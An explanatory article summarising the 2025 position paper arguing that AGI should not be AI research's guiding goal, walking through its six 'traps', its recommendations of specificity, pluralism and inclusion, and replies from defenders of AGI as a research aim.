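# "Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research": the 2025 position paper, its arguments and the replies

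## The paper and the goal it opposes

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made it part of its mission, and many researchers elsewhere treat it as the aim of their work, whether or not they say so. In February 2025, sixteen researchers argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) that this aim makes it harder for AI researchers to choose good goals, and that they should stop using it to guide their work.

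### Four meanings of AGI

"Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" does not offer its own definition of AGI, because the dispute over the term's meaning is a large part of its subject. Its appendix instead has nineteen entries, dated from 1976 to 2024, on AGI and related terms such as "strong AI" and "superintelligence". Four of the entries are enough to show how little people who use the term may have in common.

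OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The standard is economic, and how the systems learn does not matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this definition influential and say that, unlike those of Chollet, Summerfield and several others, it does not explicitly emphasise generality. They also cite press reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

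François Chollet, an AI researcher known for a puzzle test called ARC, defines AGI as a system that picks up new skills efficiently and solves problems that nobody designed or trained it for. In his view, we will know AGI has arrived when we can no longer devise tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid of AGI levels instead of a single threshold, modelled on the official levels for self-driving cars. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a given task compared with people, and the other is generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. They associated each level with measurements, risks and ways of working with people.

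The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield doubts that intelligence is a single thing that can be ranked. He argues that it takes many forms across species and cultures, each dependent on a body, an environment and a set of aims. In his view, the reason to build AI that resembles human intelligence is practical. People will use it for human purposes, so it should think in ways they can follow.

Suppose a company trains a separate system for every common office job, at enormous expense, and each one beats the people who do that job. The company has a fair claim to AGI under OpenAI's charter but none under Chollet's definition, since no system learned anything beyond its training. A system that masters any unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples but cannot hold down a job would have a fair claim under Chollet's definition but none under OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues could place both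 systems on their grid without choosing between them, and Summerfield would want to know whom they help and whether those people can understand them.

The appendix also contains sharper conflicts. Mark Gubrud wrote in 1997 that an advanced AGI need not be conscious, but according to a 2015 entry, a strong AI would have to be. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig prefer a scorecard with many dimensions to a yes-or-no test, yet they titled their 2023 essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here".

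The phrase "north-star goal" also comes from Morris and colleagues, who used it for the ambition to reach human-level intelligence. They traced that ambition to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI research its name. A north star here means a single distant aim that guides a whole field. Morris and colleagues want to keep AGI as an aim and describe it better, so the sixteen authors took the phrase in their title from some of the most careful people who disagree with them.

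### How the paper came about

In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of the paper's authors for Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. Borhane Blili-Hamelin recalled that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, had started the project in the spring of 2023 by asking colleagues to write a critique of AGI together as a very large group. Blili-Hamelin had no particular interest in AGI at the time, but joined because Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li, another author, had noticed that critics of human intelligence research and critics of AI evaluation had separately reached the same conclusions about how such measurement goes wrong.

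Blili-Hamelin, then at the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, and Christopher Graziul of the University of Chicago share first authorship. Ten of the sixteen authors listed a university or college in the United States, France or Germany. Katherine Heller and Andrew Smart worked at Google, and Hancox-Li worked at the start-up Vijil. Margaret Mitchell is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The "levels" proposal came from Google DeepMind, so both sides of the dispute include people from industry.

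The co-authors held a variety of views, as one of them mentions in Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. The interview with Hendrix also shows this. Blili-Hamelin described being surprised by how many accounts of AGI were thoughtful, while Eryk Salvaggio, who teaches at the Rochester Institute of Technology, called AGI a form of faith.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 6 February 2025. Sixteen days earlier, at a White House event for the Stargate data-centre project, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank had told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. The final version, *Position*, appeared in July 2025 in the position-paper track of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the abstract of an earlier preprint, they asked researchers to be specific about engineering and societal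 goals. In the published abstract, they added science, asking for specificity in "scientific, engineering, and societal goals". The addition makes sense because much of their complaint is about bad science.

### The argument in outline

The thesis is a chain of three steps.

1. AI research already has six problems that get in the way of choosing good goals.
2. Talk of AGI makes each of the six worse.
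3. So AI researchers should stop treating AGI as the goal that guides their field.

The authors call the six problems "traps", a word they borrow from earlier work on fairness in machine learning. In their own terms, the traps and the remedies are:

- Traps: Illusion of Consensus, Supercharging Bad Science and Presuming Value-Neutrality, then Goal Lottery, Generality Debt and Normalized Exclusion.
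- Recommendations: specificity, pluralism and inclusion in the setting of goals.

Few people who follow AI research would strongly dispute the first step. Blili-Hamelin acknowledged to Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second step, that talk of AGI leaves research in worse shape than some other ambition would have. Examples of poor machine-learning research support only the first step, and evidence for the second is harder to find.

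The third step follows from the second only if nobody could repair the damage more easily by improving the definition of AGI. The paper devotes its closing pages to this premise.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also somewhat loose about what does the aggravating. They name "AGI discourse" in the abstract and "pursuit of AGI" on their conference slides. Either can occur without the other. One laboratory might build ever broader systems without using the term "AGI", while another uses it in its pitch to investors and sells a narrow product. Researchers can help by talking differently if the talk does the harm, but dropping the term would change very little if the pursuit does. Most of the paper's argument concerns the talk, although the title is about a goal.

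### What the authors do not claim

The authors make a weaker claim than their title may suggest. They do not argue that AGI is impossible, and Mitchell expected companies to declare before long that they had reached it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also don't think a concept is bad just because people dispute it. People dispute the meaning of privacy and fairness too. They cite work that treats the argument over privacy as useful, because it lets the idea adapt as technology and society change. In their slides, they write that contested ideas "aren't a problem, unless people ignore these tensions". They want researchers to argue about AGI openly and to treat the argument as a disagreement about what matters.

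Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are less consistent about unifying goals. In a footnote to their call for pluralism, they write that they do not reject a single shared goal on principle. They cite the climate crisis as a case where strong consensus may become crucial, and object only when researchers assume from the start that such consensus is necessary or best. The plain-language summary on the conference's page for *Position* goes further, saying that if specificity and pluralism are the remedies, researchers should avoid unifying north-star goals "altogether". It is fairer to hold them to the footnote, since they go on to name a unifying goal they could accept, the benefit of human beings.

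### Researchers first, policymakers second

The paper is written for AI researchers. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the group could have written a different paper for policymakers or civil society, but chose to address people who do technical work and may not care for debates about big words. It chose them because governments and the public need someone to tell them which claims about AI are hype, and in Blili-Hamelin's view that duty falls especially on the research community, since everyone else relies on the evidence it produces.

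So the advice to policymakers comes mainly from the interview, where Hendrix asked for it directly and got three rather different answers.

Blili-Hamelin said policymakers should pay less attention to whoever tells the most exciting story, and ask what kind of consensus matters, when it matters and how to reach it. A few companies have written AGI into their charters, he said, but elsewhere the goal is part of how groups govern themselves informally, with no document or process that anyone could amend.

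Mitchell gave the most practical advice, which was to ask what specifically a technology should be useful for, and what its makers would have to demonstrate for each use before anyone accepts that it works. An official deciding whether to buy an AI system could ask a vendor those questions without having any view on AGI.

Salvaggio went furthest, advising readers to treat AGI as a political proposal ("Stop treating it like a technology") and to ask whether they would accept that proposal if it came attached to any other machine. Salvaggio's example was a proposed test for AGI based on whether a machine can turn a small seed fund into a million dollars. Such a test reveals more about the society its inventor has in mind than about the machine. Salvaggio claims more than the paper needs to. A researcher could agree with the paper that definitions of AGI carry political values and still think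 that AGI is also a technical aim that people can make progress on.

### What a position paper can show

A position paper argues for what a field should do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected no new data. They rely on reasoning and on a very long list of other people's work, from measurements of benchmark leakage to philosophical essays on intelligence. A cited study may show that a problem exists, or it may show that AGI makes the problem worse. Only the second kind of study supports the step in the three-step chain that needs more evidence.

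This is normal, or nearly so, for position papers. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) collected 191 position papers submitted in 2025 to ICML and to NeurIPS, the other large machine-learning conference with such a track. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to classify each paper three times, and kept the majority answer. By this classification, about three-quarters of the papers proposed a change to an existing practice. Only one stated outright what observation would undermine its position, although such an observation was classed as inferable for all 191. A second language model gave the same answer about explicit statements in every case, but this is weak confirmation because its input included the first model's answers.

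They also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a paper's average review score and how closely its thesis rested on empirical material. Acceptance at ICML therefore means that reviewers found the AGI paper worth discussing, but it is little evidence of how well the paper's claims would hold up if tested.

Yang and colleagues list the AGI paper among the 73 accepted ICML papers in their pool, but they report only totals, not a label for each paper. Their scheme separates papers that call for reforming an existing practice from papers that call for a new direction. The AGI paper would be hard to classify because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues plainly want both. One paper in the pool stated a test of its own position, but the totals do not show which one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues come closest to stating such a test when they admit that they "cannot rule out" efforts that would ease the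 same problems while keeping AGI as a goal, though they do not say how anyone would find out if they were wrong.

One could test part of the argument by matching papers that present their results as progress towards AGI with papers of similar date and method that do not, and comparing how well the two groups define what they claim to measure. If the AGI papers did no worse, that would cast doubt on the second step, at least for the charge of bad science. The charges about hidden values and about who gets to choose the goals would need different evidence.

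## The six traps, argument by argument

For most of the traps, the authors show that the problem exists much better than they show that talk of AGI makes it worse.

### Illusion of Consensus

People fall into this trap when they use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, "AGI" appears so often in the press, marketing and research papers that it feels familiar, and people stop asking what exactly anyone is trying to build. Margaret Mitchell had worked at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people and AGI was not part of it. In the interview with Hendrix, Mitchell argued that the pursuit of AGI sidelines the hard questions about whether such technology works.

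Researchers also disagree about privacy and fairness, but they do so openly. One test of fairness in lending requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in every group. Another requires the lender to reject good borrowers at the same rate in every group, and to accept bad ones at the same rate in every group. If the groups repay at different rates, a lender that makes both kinds of mistake cannot pass both tests. Anyone who publishes a "fair" lending model therefore expects to be asked which test it passes and has an answer ready.

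Papers on AGI can do without a precise definition of the term. In *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model*, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2021) concede that none exists, then list three features on which they say people broadly agree. All three concern the breadth of a system's abilities or how it copes with something new, and none is OpenAI's economic standard.

At least some papers do fall into this trap. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and say that the "vast majority" of references to AGI do, but they give no count. The disagreement is well known among specialists. The paper quotes Summerfield's remark that nobody really knows what an AGI would look like, and it exempts Morris and colleagues from this criticism. The illusion of agreement is probably strongest among journalists, investors and officials, who are not the paper's intended audience.

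### Supercharging Bad Science

"Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" argues here that vague concepts and loose experiments in pursuit of AGI worsen three weaknesses that AI research already has.

**Underspecified goals.** If researchers do not say precisely what they want to measure, no result can count against them, and nobody can tell whether their test measures what it is meant to. The paper calls this second problem one of external validity, though measurement specialists more often say "construct validity".

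*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) shows how common the problem is. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned ideas with no agreed meaning. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmarks can mislead even when their subject is clear. Some borrow questions from maths exams that ban calculators, where the examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence of how a model would handle harder numbers.

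*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out a standard check for whether benchmarks measure the same ability. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and the scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores for unrelated abilities. Researchers can run this check even though "mathematical reasoning" is vague. AGI could make matters worse by making the check uninformative. Nobody expects a test of economic output and a puzzle test to agree just because both are called tests of AGI, so a disagreement between them doesn't refute anything.

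**Science confused with engineering.** An engineer needs to know whether a system works, while a scientist also wants to know whether it works for the reason proposed. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical machine-learning paper as a report that a new model beats older ones on a benchmark. Such papers imply that the result holds more widely, but outsiders often cannot refute that claim because the researchers have not disclosed all the choices that affected the result. Eryk Salvaggio told Hendrix about the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who studied the builders of expert systems in the 1990s and found that their main question was "Does it work?" Salvaggio thinks that the habit persists and that when a new language model does something impressive, people take it as confirming whatever theory they already had of why it can do so.

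**Exploratory work presented as confirmatory.** Exploratory research looks for patterns, while confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* that most experiments in the field are exploratory but presented as confirmatory. Researchers usually test a new method in the same paper that introduces it, on datasets they picked, against competing methods they know less well. Herrmann and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times in which any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the choice of data and scoring.

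Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' best example is the paper by Fei and colleagues, who trained a model on 650 million pairs of images and text from the Chinese web. To see what the model "imagines" for a phrase, they started from random noise and adjusted the image until the model's encoding of it matched its encoding of the phrase. For "mountains with snow", the ground turned white and blue. They conclude from pictures like this that the model has "strong imagination ability", and they call their work a "transformative stride towards AGI". The pictures are good evidence that the model associates words with suitable visual features. But Fei and colleagues describe imagination only loosely, as scenes coming to mind when people hear words, and it is unclear what picture would have counted against their conclusion.

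The other example, on "world models", is weaker than it looks. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark fed the names of nearly 40,000 places to Meta's Llama-2 language models and fitted a linear formula, or "probe", to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. With the largest model, the probe explained about 91% of the variation in location for places not used to fit it. They concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

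Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, replied by extracting a rough world map from a small, untrained neural network. They also built probes that predicted inflation from a language model's processing of central-bank statements. Compared with random noise, the probes predicted higher inflation from sentences about rising prices and lower inflation from sentences about falling prices. But they showed a slightly weaker version of the same pattern for sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds, which one would not expect if the model understood the economy.

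Altmeyer and colleagues gave their untrained network noisy coordinates as part of its input, whereas Llama-2 received only names. Their experiment is a good warning about probes, but it does not refute Gurnee and Tegmark, who write in the revised version of their paper that they "conjecture, but do not show" that a fuller world model lies behind what they found. More importantly, Gurnee and Tegmark do not present their result as progress towards AGI, so if they overclaimed, AGI framing was not the cause. Only the "imagination" example combines bad science with AGI framing, and one example is not enough to show that the framing caused the bad science.

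### Presuming Value-Neutrality

Researchers fall into this trap when they present a goal as purely technical although it depends on political, social or ethical choices. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body and also judges its condition to be good. Someone who calls an action intelligent likewise describes it and approves of it. Anyone who designs an intelligence test therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having.

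The authors' target is "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 as a mathematical definition for any agent, human or machine. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, write it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all environments, V is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and w is that environment's weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight.

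Suppose there are only two environments, a trading game and a nursing task. Agent A scores 0.9 at trading and 0.3 at nursing, and agent B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If trading has a weight of 0.7 and nursing 0.3, A is more intelligent, by 0.72 to 0.59. If the weights are swapped, B is more intelligent, by 0.71 to 0.48, even though both agents perform exactly as before.

Some researchers, whom Oldenburg and colleagues call pluralists, would refuse to add up the scores because they think intelligence takes many forms that no common scale can rank. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works very well in a desert but would fail badly in a forest. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a problem too, because if every successful adaptation counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

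Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart also object that the formula scores agents on how well they achieve goals, regardless of whether the goals are good. A machine that turned the world into paperclips could score very highly. The three would like people to at least consider machines that can question the goals they are given.

Legg and Hutter have a decent reply. Physicists define "work" without asking whether the work is worth doing, and this does no harm as long as nobody mixes up the two meanings. A definition of intelligence could likewise describe it without judging its worth. But when people make a high score the aim of a research field, they need a reason to want it, and they can easily forget to give one because "intelligence" already sounds good. This is a fairly strong argument about AGI in particular, though it does not apply to every account of AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and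 Smart credit OpenAI's charter with being unusually explicit about the value it centres, which is economic. They also report similar criticism outside AGI, of the official levels for self-driving cars, which critics accuse of promoting one vision of transport under the cover of clear terminology.

### Goal Lottery

In a goal lottery, incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal that lacks scientific, engineering or societal merit. The trap is modelled on Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which uses that phrase for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better.

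Hooker's main example is the long neglect of neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network to reduce its errors. But neural networks need vast numbers of simple multiplications at once, and ordinary processors were bad at this. In the 2000s, researchers discovered that video game chips were good at it. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, a paper reported doing the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that newer chips suit Transformers, the design behind most language models, and may likewise hold back alternatives.

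Unlike Hooker, who writes about methods, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write about goals. Their best example of a goal that spreads through incentives is the pursuit of top benchmark scores. A record score brings prestige and money, even when the test questions have leaked into the training data or the developers have tuned the model to the test. Researchers chased high scores long before AGI was fashionable. The authors suspect that AGI makes this worse by attracting publicity, and they expect even Chollet's ARC, which he designed to encourage new approaches, to become another competition for high scores. That is plausible, but they do not measure how much extra score-chasing the publicity causes.

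"Stop treating AGI as the north-star goal of AI research" cites the neglect of neural networks to show that gatekeepers can sideline a good research agenda for decades. The example fits the paper's case against AGI poorly, because AGI was itself a minority interest in the early 2000s. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin settled on the term around 2002 as a title for a book about broadly capable AI, when most of the field worked on narrow systems. A committee that funded only goals of proven merit would have rejected both AGI and neural networks.

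The authors can answer that they want many goals and do not propose to ban any. The history of neural networks supports that position well. It does not support the view that AGI lacks merit, and it should make anyone cautious about using current opinion to decide which goals have merit. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware, and it is at least as hard to know how a goal would have fared with different incentives.

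### Generality Debt

"Technical debt" is a programmer's term for shortcuts that save time now and cost more later. Researchers run up generality debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, or how anyone should test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning:

1. covering a variety of tasks
2. being trainable for any task, as opposed to performing many predefined ones
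3. coping with tasks or data that were absent from training
4. handling many kinds of input and output
5. performing in ways that surprise people
6. pursuing a variety of goals
7. accepting problems stated in a general language
8. having a general internal representation.

Suppose a city council buys a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. The chatbot can translate, summarise and draft letters, and it accepts any request in ordinary English, so it is general in the first and seventh senses. Then the government changes the benefit rules. Nobody gives the chatbot the new rules, and it confidently applies the old ones to cases unlike any in its training data. It is not general in the third sense, which is the one the council needed. The maker of a dedicated benefits program would have had to write down which rules it covered and who would update them. Everyone postponed that work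 for the chatbot because it was "general", and tenants now get incorrect letters.

Mitchell told Hendrix of a similar problem with training data, complaining that developers collect newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, do not look closely at what they have, and call the result general. Tests can hide the same vagueness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims AGI chooses the set.

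Generality isn't bad in itself. General-purpose computers were an improvement on the first machines, which could do only one kind of job, and their builders could not have listed every use in advance and did not need to. Taking on generality debt can be sensible if someone then decides on uses and tests before each deployment. The council's problem could have arisen without any talk of AGI, from a flexible product and a careless buyer. Still, the idea of a machine that will eventually do everything gives its makers a standing excuse not to say what it should do now, so this trap is more closely linked to AGI than most of the others.

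### Normalized Exclusion

The last trap is routinely excluding people and expertise from decisions about the goals of AI research. The paper's best-known example of excluding communities is photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, a problem it describes as unresolved more than eight years later. Wider consultation might have caught this serious failure, but the software's makers were trying to sort photographs, not build AGI. The more general argument about AGI is that people who promise a technology that will change everyone's life ought to consult far more widely than AI companies do, and that a definition based on profit is unlikely to reflect what most communities need.

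The argument about disciplines is better. AGI researchers aim to match human intelligence, but the authors complain that they often ignore the debates psychologists and cognitive scientists have had about it for generations. The promise of a system that knows medicine, mathematics and everything else also weakens the reason to consult doctors and mathematicians. Mitchell told Hendrix that this follows directly from refusing to break generality into its parts. Salvaggio described a loop in which people who believe in AGI choose to work on it, are rewarded, and then decide who else may join. The complaint about ignoring other disciplines has obvious exceptions. Summerfield is a neuroscientist, and Chollet draws on the psychology of general intelligence, though Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart think he takes too much of it for granted.

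The need for computing power excludes people more directly. The amount needed to train leading models has doubled every few months, and even top universities have only a fraction of what large companies use. Whoever can pay for the experiments has a large say in what the field studies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI makes this worse because current efforts to reach it depend on scale. But a company that only wanted to build the best coding assistant would have bought many of the same chips. If the disparity comes from the commercial success of large models, it would remain even if the field stopped treating AGI as its goal.

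### The missing comparison

Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every one of the bad-science problems exists without AGI, but that the vague language of AGI makes them "much worse". To support that claim, someone would have to compare research that invokes AGI with similar research that does not.

None of the main studies behind the bad-science section tests whether researchers who write about AGI do worse science than colleagues who study the same models and never mention it. Herrmann and colleagues discuss machine learning as a whole, and Hullman and colleagues compare it with psychology. Altmeyer and colleagues come closest. They found meaningful patterns in very simple tools, such as a standard statistical summary of bond yields, and they observe that nobody had linked those tools to AGI, although people had treated similar patterns in language models as signs of human-like intelligence.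 This is good evidence of a double standard, but the comparison is between simple and complex models, not between the two groups of researchers.

The review by Bean and colleagues, which came out nine months after the first version of the AGI paper, would be a good place to start. Its reviewers have already recorded which benchmark papers define what they measure and which use statistical tests, so someone would only have to sort the papers by whether they invoke AGI. The result might be noisy, since pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Papers on AGI also deal with broad abilities that are hard to define under any name, so it would be fairest to compare them with papers on other broad subjects, such as alignment, where Bean and colleagues also found that definitions are often disputed.

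## What the authors propose instead, and the case for keeping AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to describe their goals in specific terms, pursue many goals by many routes, and let more people help to choose them. They match these three recommendations to the traps that each should relieve:

| Trap | Specificity | Pluralism | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
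| Supercharging Bad Science | Yes | | |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Yes | | Yes |
| Goal Lottery | Yes | Yes | |
| Generality Debt | Yes | | |
| Normalized Exclusion | | Yes | Yes |

The authors expect specificity to help most, and they offer it as a remedy for every trap except exclusion. They argue that when a goal is vague, whoever builds the system decides the details, and outsiders may be wrong about what it achieves. Specificity is also their only remedy for bad science and generality debt. Relying on it so heavily weakens their case a little, because researchers can be specific about tests and uses without giving up AGI as a goal.

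To support pluralism, the authors suggest spreading computing power more evenly over different goals and approaches, instead of devoting most of it to AGI. Companies own much of that computing power, so researchers cannot do this alone, but they have some influence over grants and public computing schemes. An even split can also leave some approaches with too little computing power to succeed. Suppose a funder has 100 units of computing time and ten approaches. If each gets 10 units, an approach that only works with 50 will look like a failure, much as neural networks did before faster chips. The funder might do better to give each approach 5 units and save the other 50 for whichever looks most promising.

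Inclusion would bring in end users, experts from other fields, people the research affects, and the workers who label training data. They would help decide what to build rather than only try out a finished product. The authors admit that technical complexity makes this hard, but think outsiders often notice problems that experts miss.

### Rewriting "progress towards AGI"

Assistive technology, Margaret Mitchell's old field, is a good test of the first recommendation. Suppose a laboratory announces that its new language model "makes progress towards AGI" because it beats the previous one on a broad set of benchmarks. In the interview with Hendrix, Mitchell advised asking what the technology is useful for and what its makers must demonstrate. The laboratory might answer that the model could help people who cannot speak and who type by looking at letters on a screen. It would guess the rest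 of each sentence so that they could talk faster.

The laboratory could then aim to help adults who type by eye movement converse at least 50% faster than with their present device, without increasing the number of sentences that come out with a meaning they did not intend. To test this, sixty users could try both devices at home for a month each, in random order. Researchers would time the conversations and ask users to mark the sentences that came out wrong. If the model missed either target, the laboratory would clearly have failed.

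The new wording makes explicit a trade-off between speed and fidelity that was hidden in the old wording. A model that guesses boldly will be faster but will more often say things the user didn't mean, and some users would rather speak slowly in their own words. Inclusion therefore means that users should help set the two targets.

Specific goals have a drawback, though. Success in this trial would not show whether the model could teach a child to read, and a company whose chatbot has thousands of uses cannot run thousands of such trials. The laboratory could also adopt this goal for the year and keep AGI as its long-term ambition, so the authors still have to explain why it should drop AGI.

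### The case for a better definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves state the opposing view, that AGI is a good north star and researchers should avoid the traps by defining it better. Their main example is the grid of AGI levels that Morris and colleagues proposed.

The bottom level of AI on the grid, "Emerging", is for systems equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" systems perform at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Exceptional" systems the 99th, while "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. A general system is placed at a level if it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. By this standard, the ChatGPT of 2023 was an Emerging AGI, although it was Competent at short essays. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was Superhuman but narrow.

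The grid does a lot to dispel the illusion of consensus. Morris and colleagues place the claim that AGI is already here at the Emerging level and OpenAI's definition nearer the Exceptional level, so two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may find that they only mean different levels. They also attach risks to the levels, such as mass job losses at Expert, so anyone using the grid to set standards would have to discuss which harms matter. Morris and colleagues want tests built from tasks that people value, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons.

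But they offer no benchmark, and leave open which tasks one should include and how many a system must pass. They expect the pass mark to be very high but below 100%. Suppose a test has twenty tasks and a system performs at the Competent level on seventeen of them, or 85%. The system is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80%, but not if the mark is 90%.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade the generality of AI agents on five levels, by how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticise Morris and colleagues for classifying systems only as "narrow" or "general".

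Google DeepMind has since tried to supply the missing tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Outside auditors would check the tasks and results. Each system's profile would show the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

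This plan is the best evidence for the opposing view. People who wanted to define AGI better arrived at specific demands, such as new tests of attention and learning. Their safeguards also answer much of the charge of bad science. Burnell and colleagues insist that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system where people will use it, which is very close to Mitchell's advice.

However, their plan doesn't settle what AGI means. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with a broad sample of adults. A system that writes legal contracts better than the median adult may still be worse than almost every lawyer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the sensible view that research definitions like these narrow the possible meanings of AGI but do not remove the ambiguity.

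### The authors' three answers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues first reply that keeping AGI conflicts with their recommendations. People often embrace AGI because they want one unifying vision for the field, and a better definition would leave that vision in place. This is a good objection to the whole field pursuing AGI, but a poor objection to some researchers pursuing it, because a field with many goals can include AGI among them.

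Their next answer is that the term AGI invites hype however well researchers define it. The words "general" and "intelligence" suggest that AGI could meet countless needs, and interested parties can use that promise to ask for money and power. This answer is harder to rebut because it does not depend on any flaw in the definitions. But if researchers dropped the term, journalists and investors could still use it, and would have fewer careful definitions to check it against. Burnell and colleagues also want to reduce hype and think better measurement will help, but nobody has shown which approach works better.

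Finally, the authors say that if the field must have an overarching goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings". They worry that people who pursue AGI lose sight of this and focus only on the technology.

The authors also concede that someone might find a way to keep AGI as a goal and avoid the traps. Researchers will go on disagreeing about AGI and producing new accounts of it, so the authors do not think they can draw definitive conclusions about all of them. This limits their thesis to AGI as people talk about it now.

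### Is human benefit specific enough?

On their slides, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the future of AI "too important to leave to a vague three-letter acronym". Their proposed replacement, "benefiting human beings", is also vague, because it does not specify who should benefit, in what way, or who may be made worse off. If the company behind the eye-typing aid recorded private conversations to improve the next version, future users would benefit but present users would lose privacy. The company could not use the goal of "benefiting human beings" to decide whether to make the recordings.

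The goal also doesn't clearly separate the authors from their opponents, because a company can pursue AGI and sincerely believe it is already doing what the authors ask. Morris and colleagues, for example, quote OpenAI's aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

The authors have two replies. First, researchers already know how to test whether a technology meets the needs of patients or other users, so they can derive specific goals from the vague one. Second, when people disagree about what counts as a benefit, the authors want democratic deliberation that leaves room for dissent and holds decision-makers accountable to those affected. Defenders of AGI can also make the first reply, because they can derive specific tests from their own vague goal, as Burnell and colleagues do.

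The two goals still differ, because a project could bring AGI closer without benefiting anyone, and that lack of benefit would be a reason to stop. Human benefit is a better reason to do the research, even though it is no better as a research plan.

### Defences of AGI as a goal

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended the vagueness of AGI by comparing it to a distant destination whose vague borders matter only on arrival. A driver who leaves Hamburg for the Alps does not need to know exactly where the Alps begin. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that a goal needs a precise definition before work can start.

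The comparison works less well if people have different goals. A company that wants to automate office jobs and a researcher who wants a machine that learns from very few examples may need different methods from the start. Today's models may also already be close to the border of what counts as AGI. According to the AI news site The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI. He thinks they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

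Other defenders of AGI were answering different critics. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, responds to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the position paper). Bennett agrees that hype has turned AGI into a Rorschach test, but says AGI is also a well-established and rigorous field. He defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and perform useful experiments.

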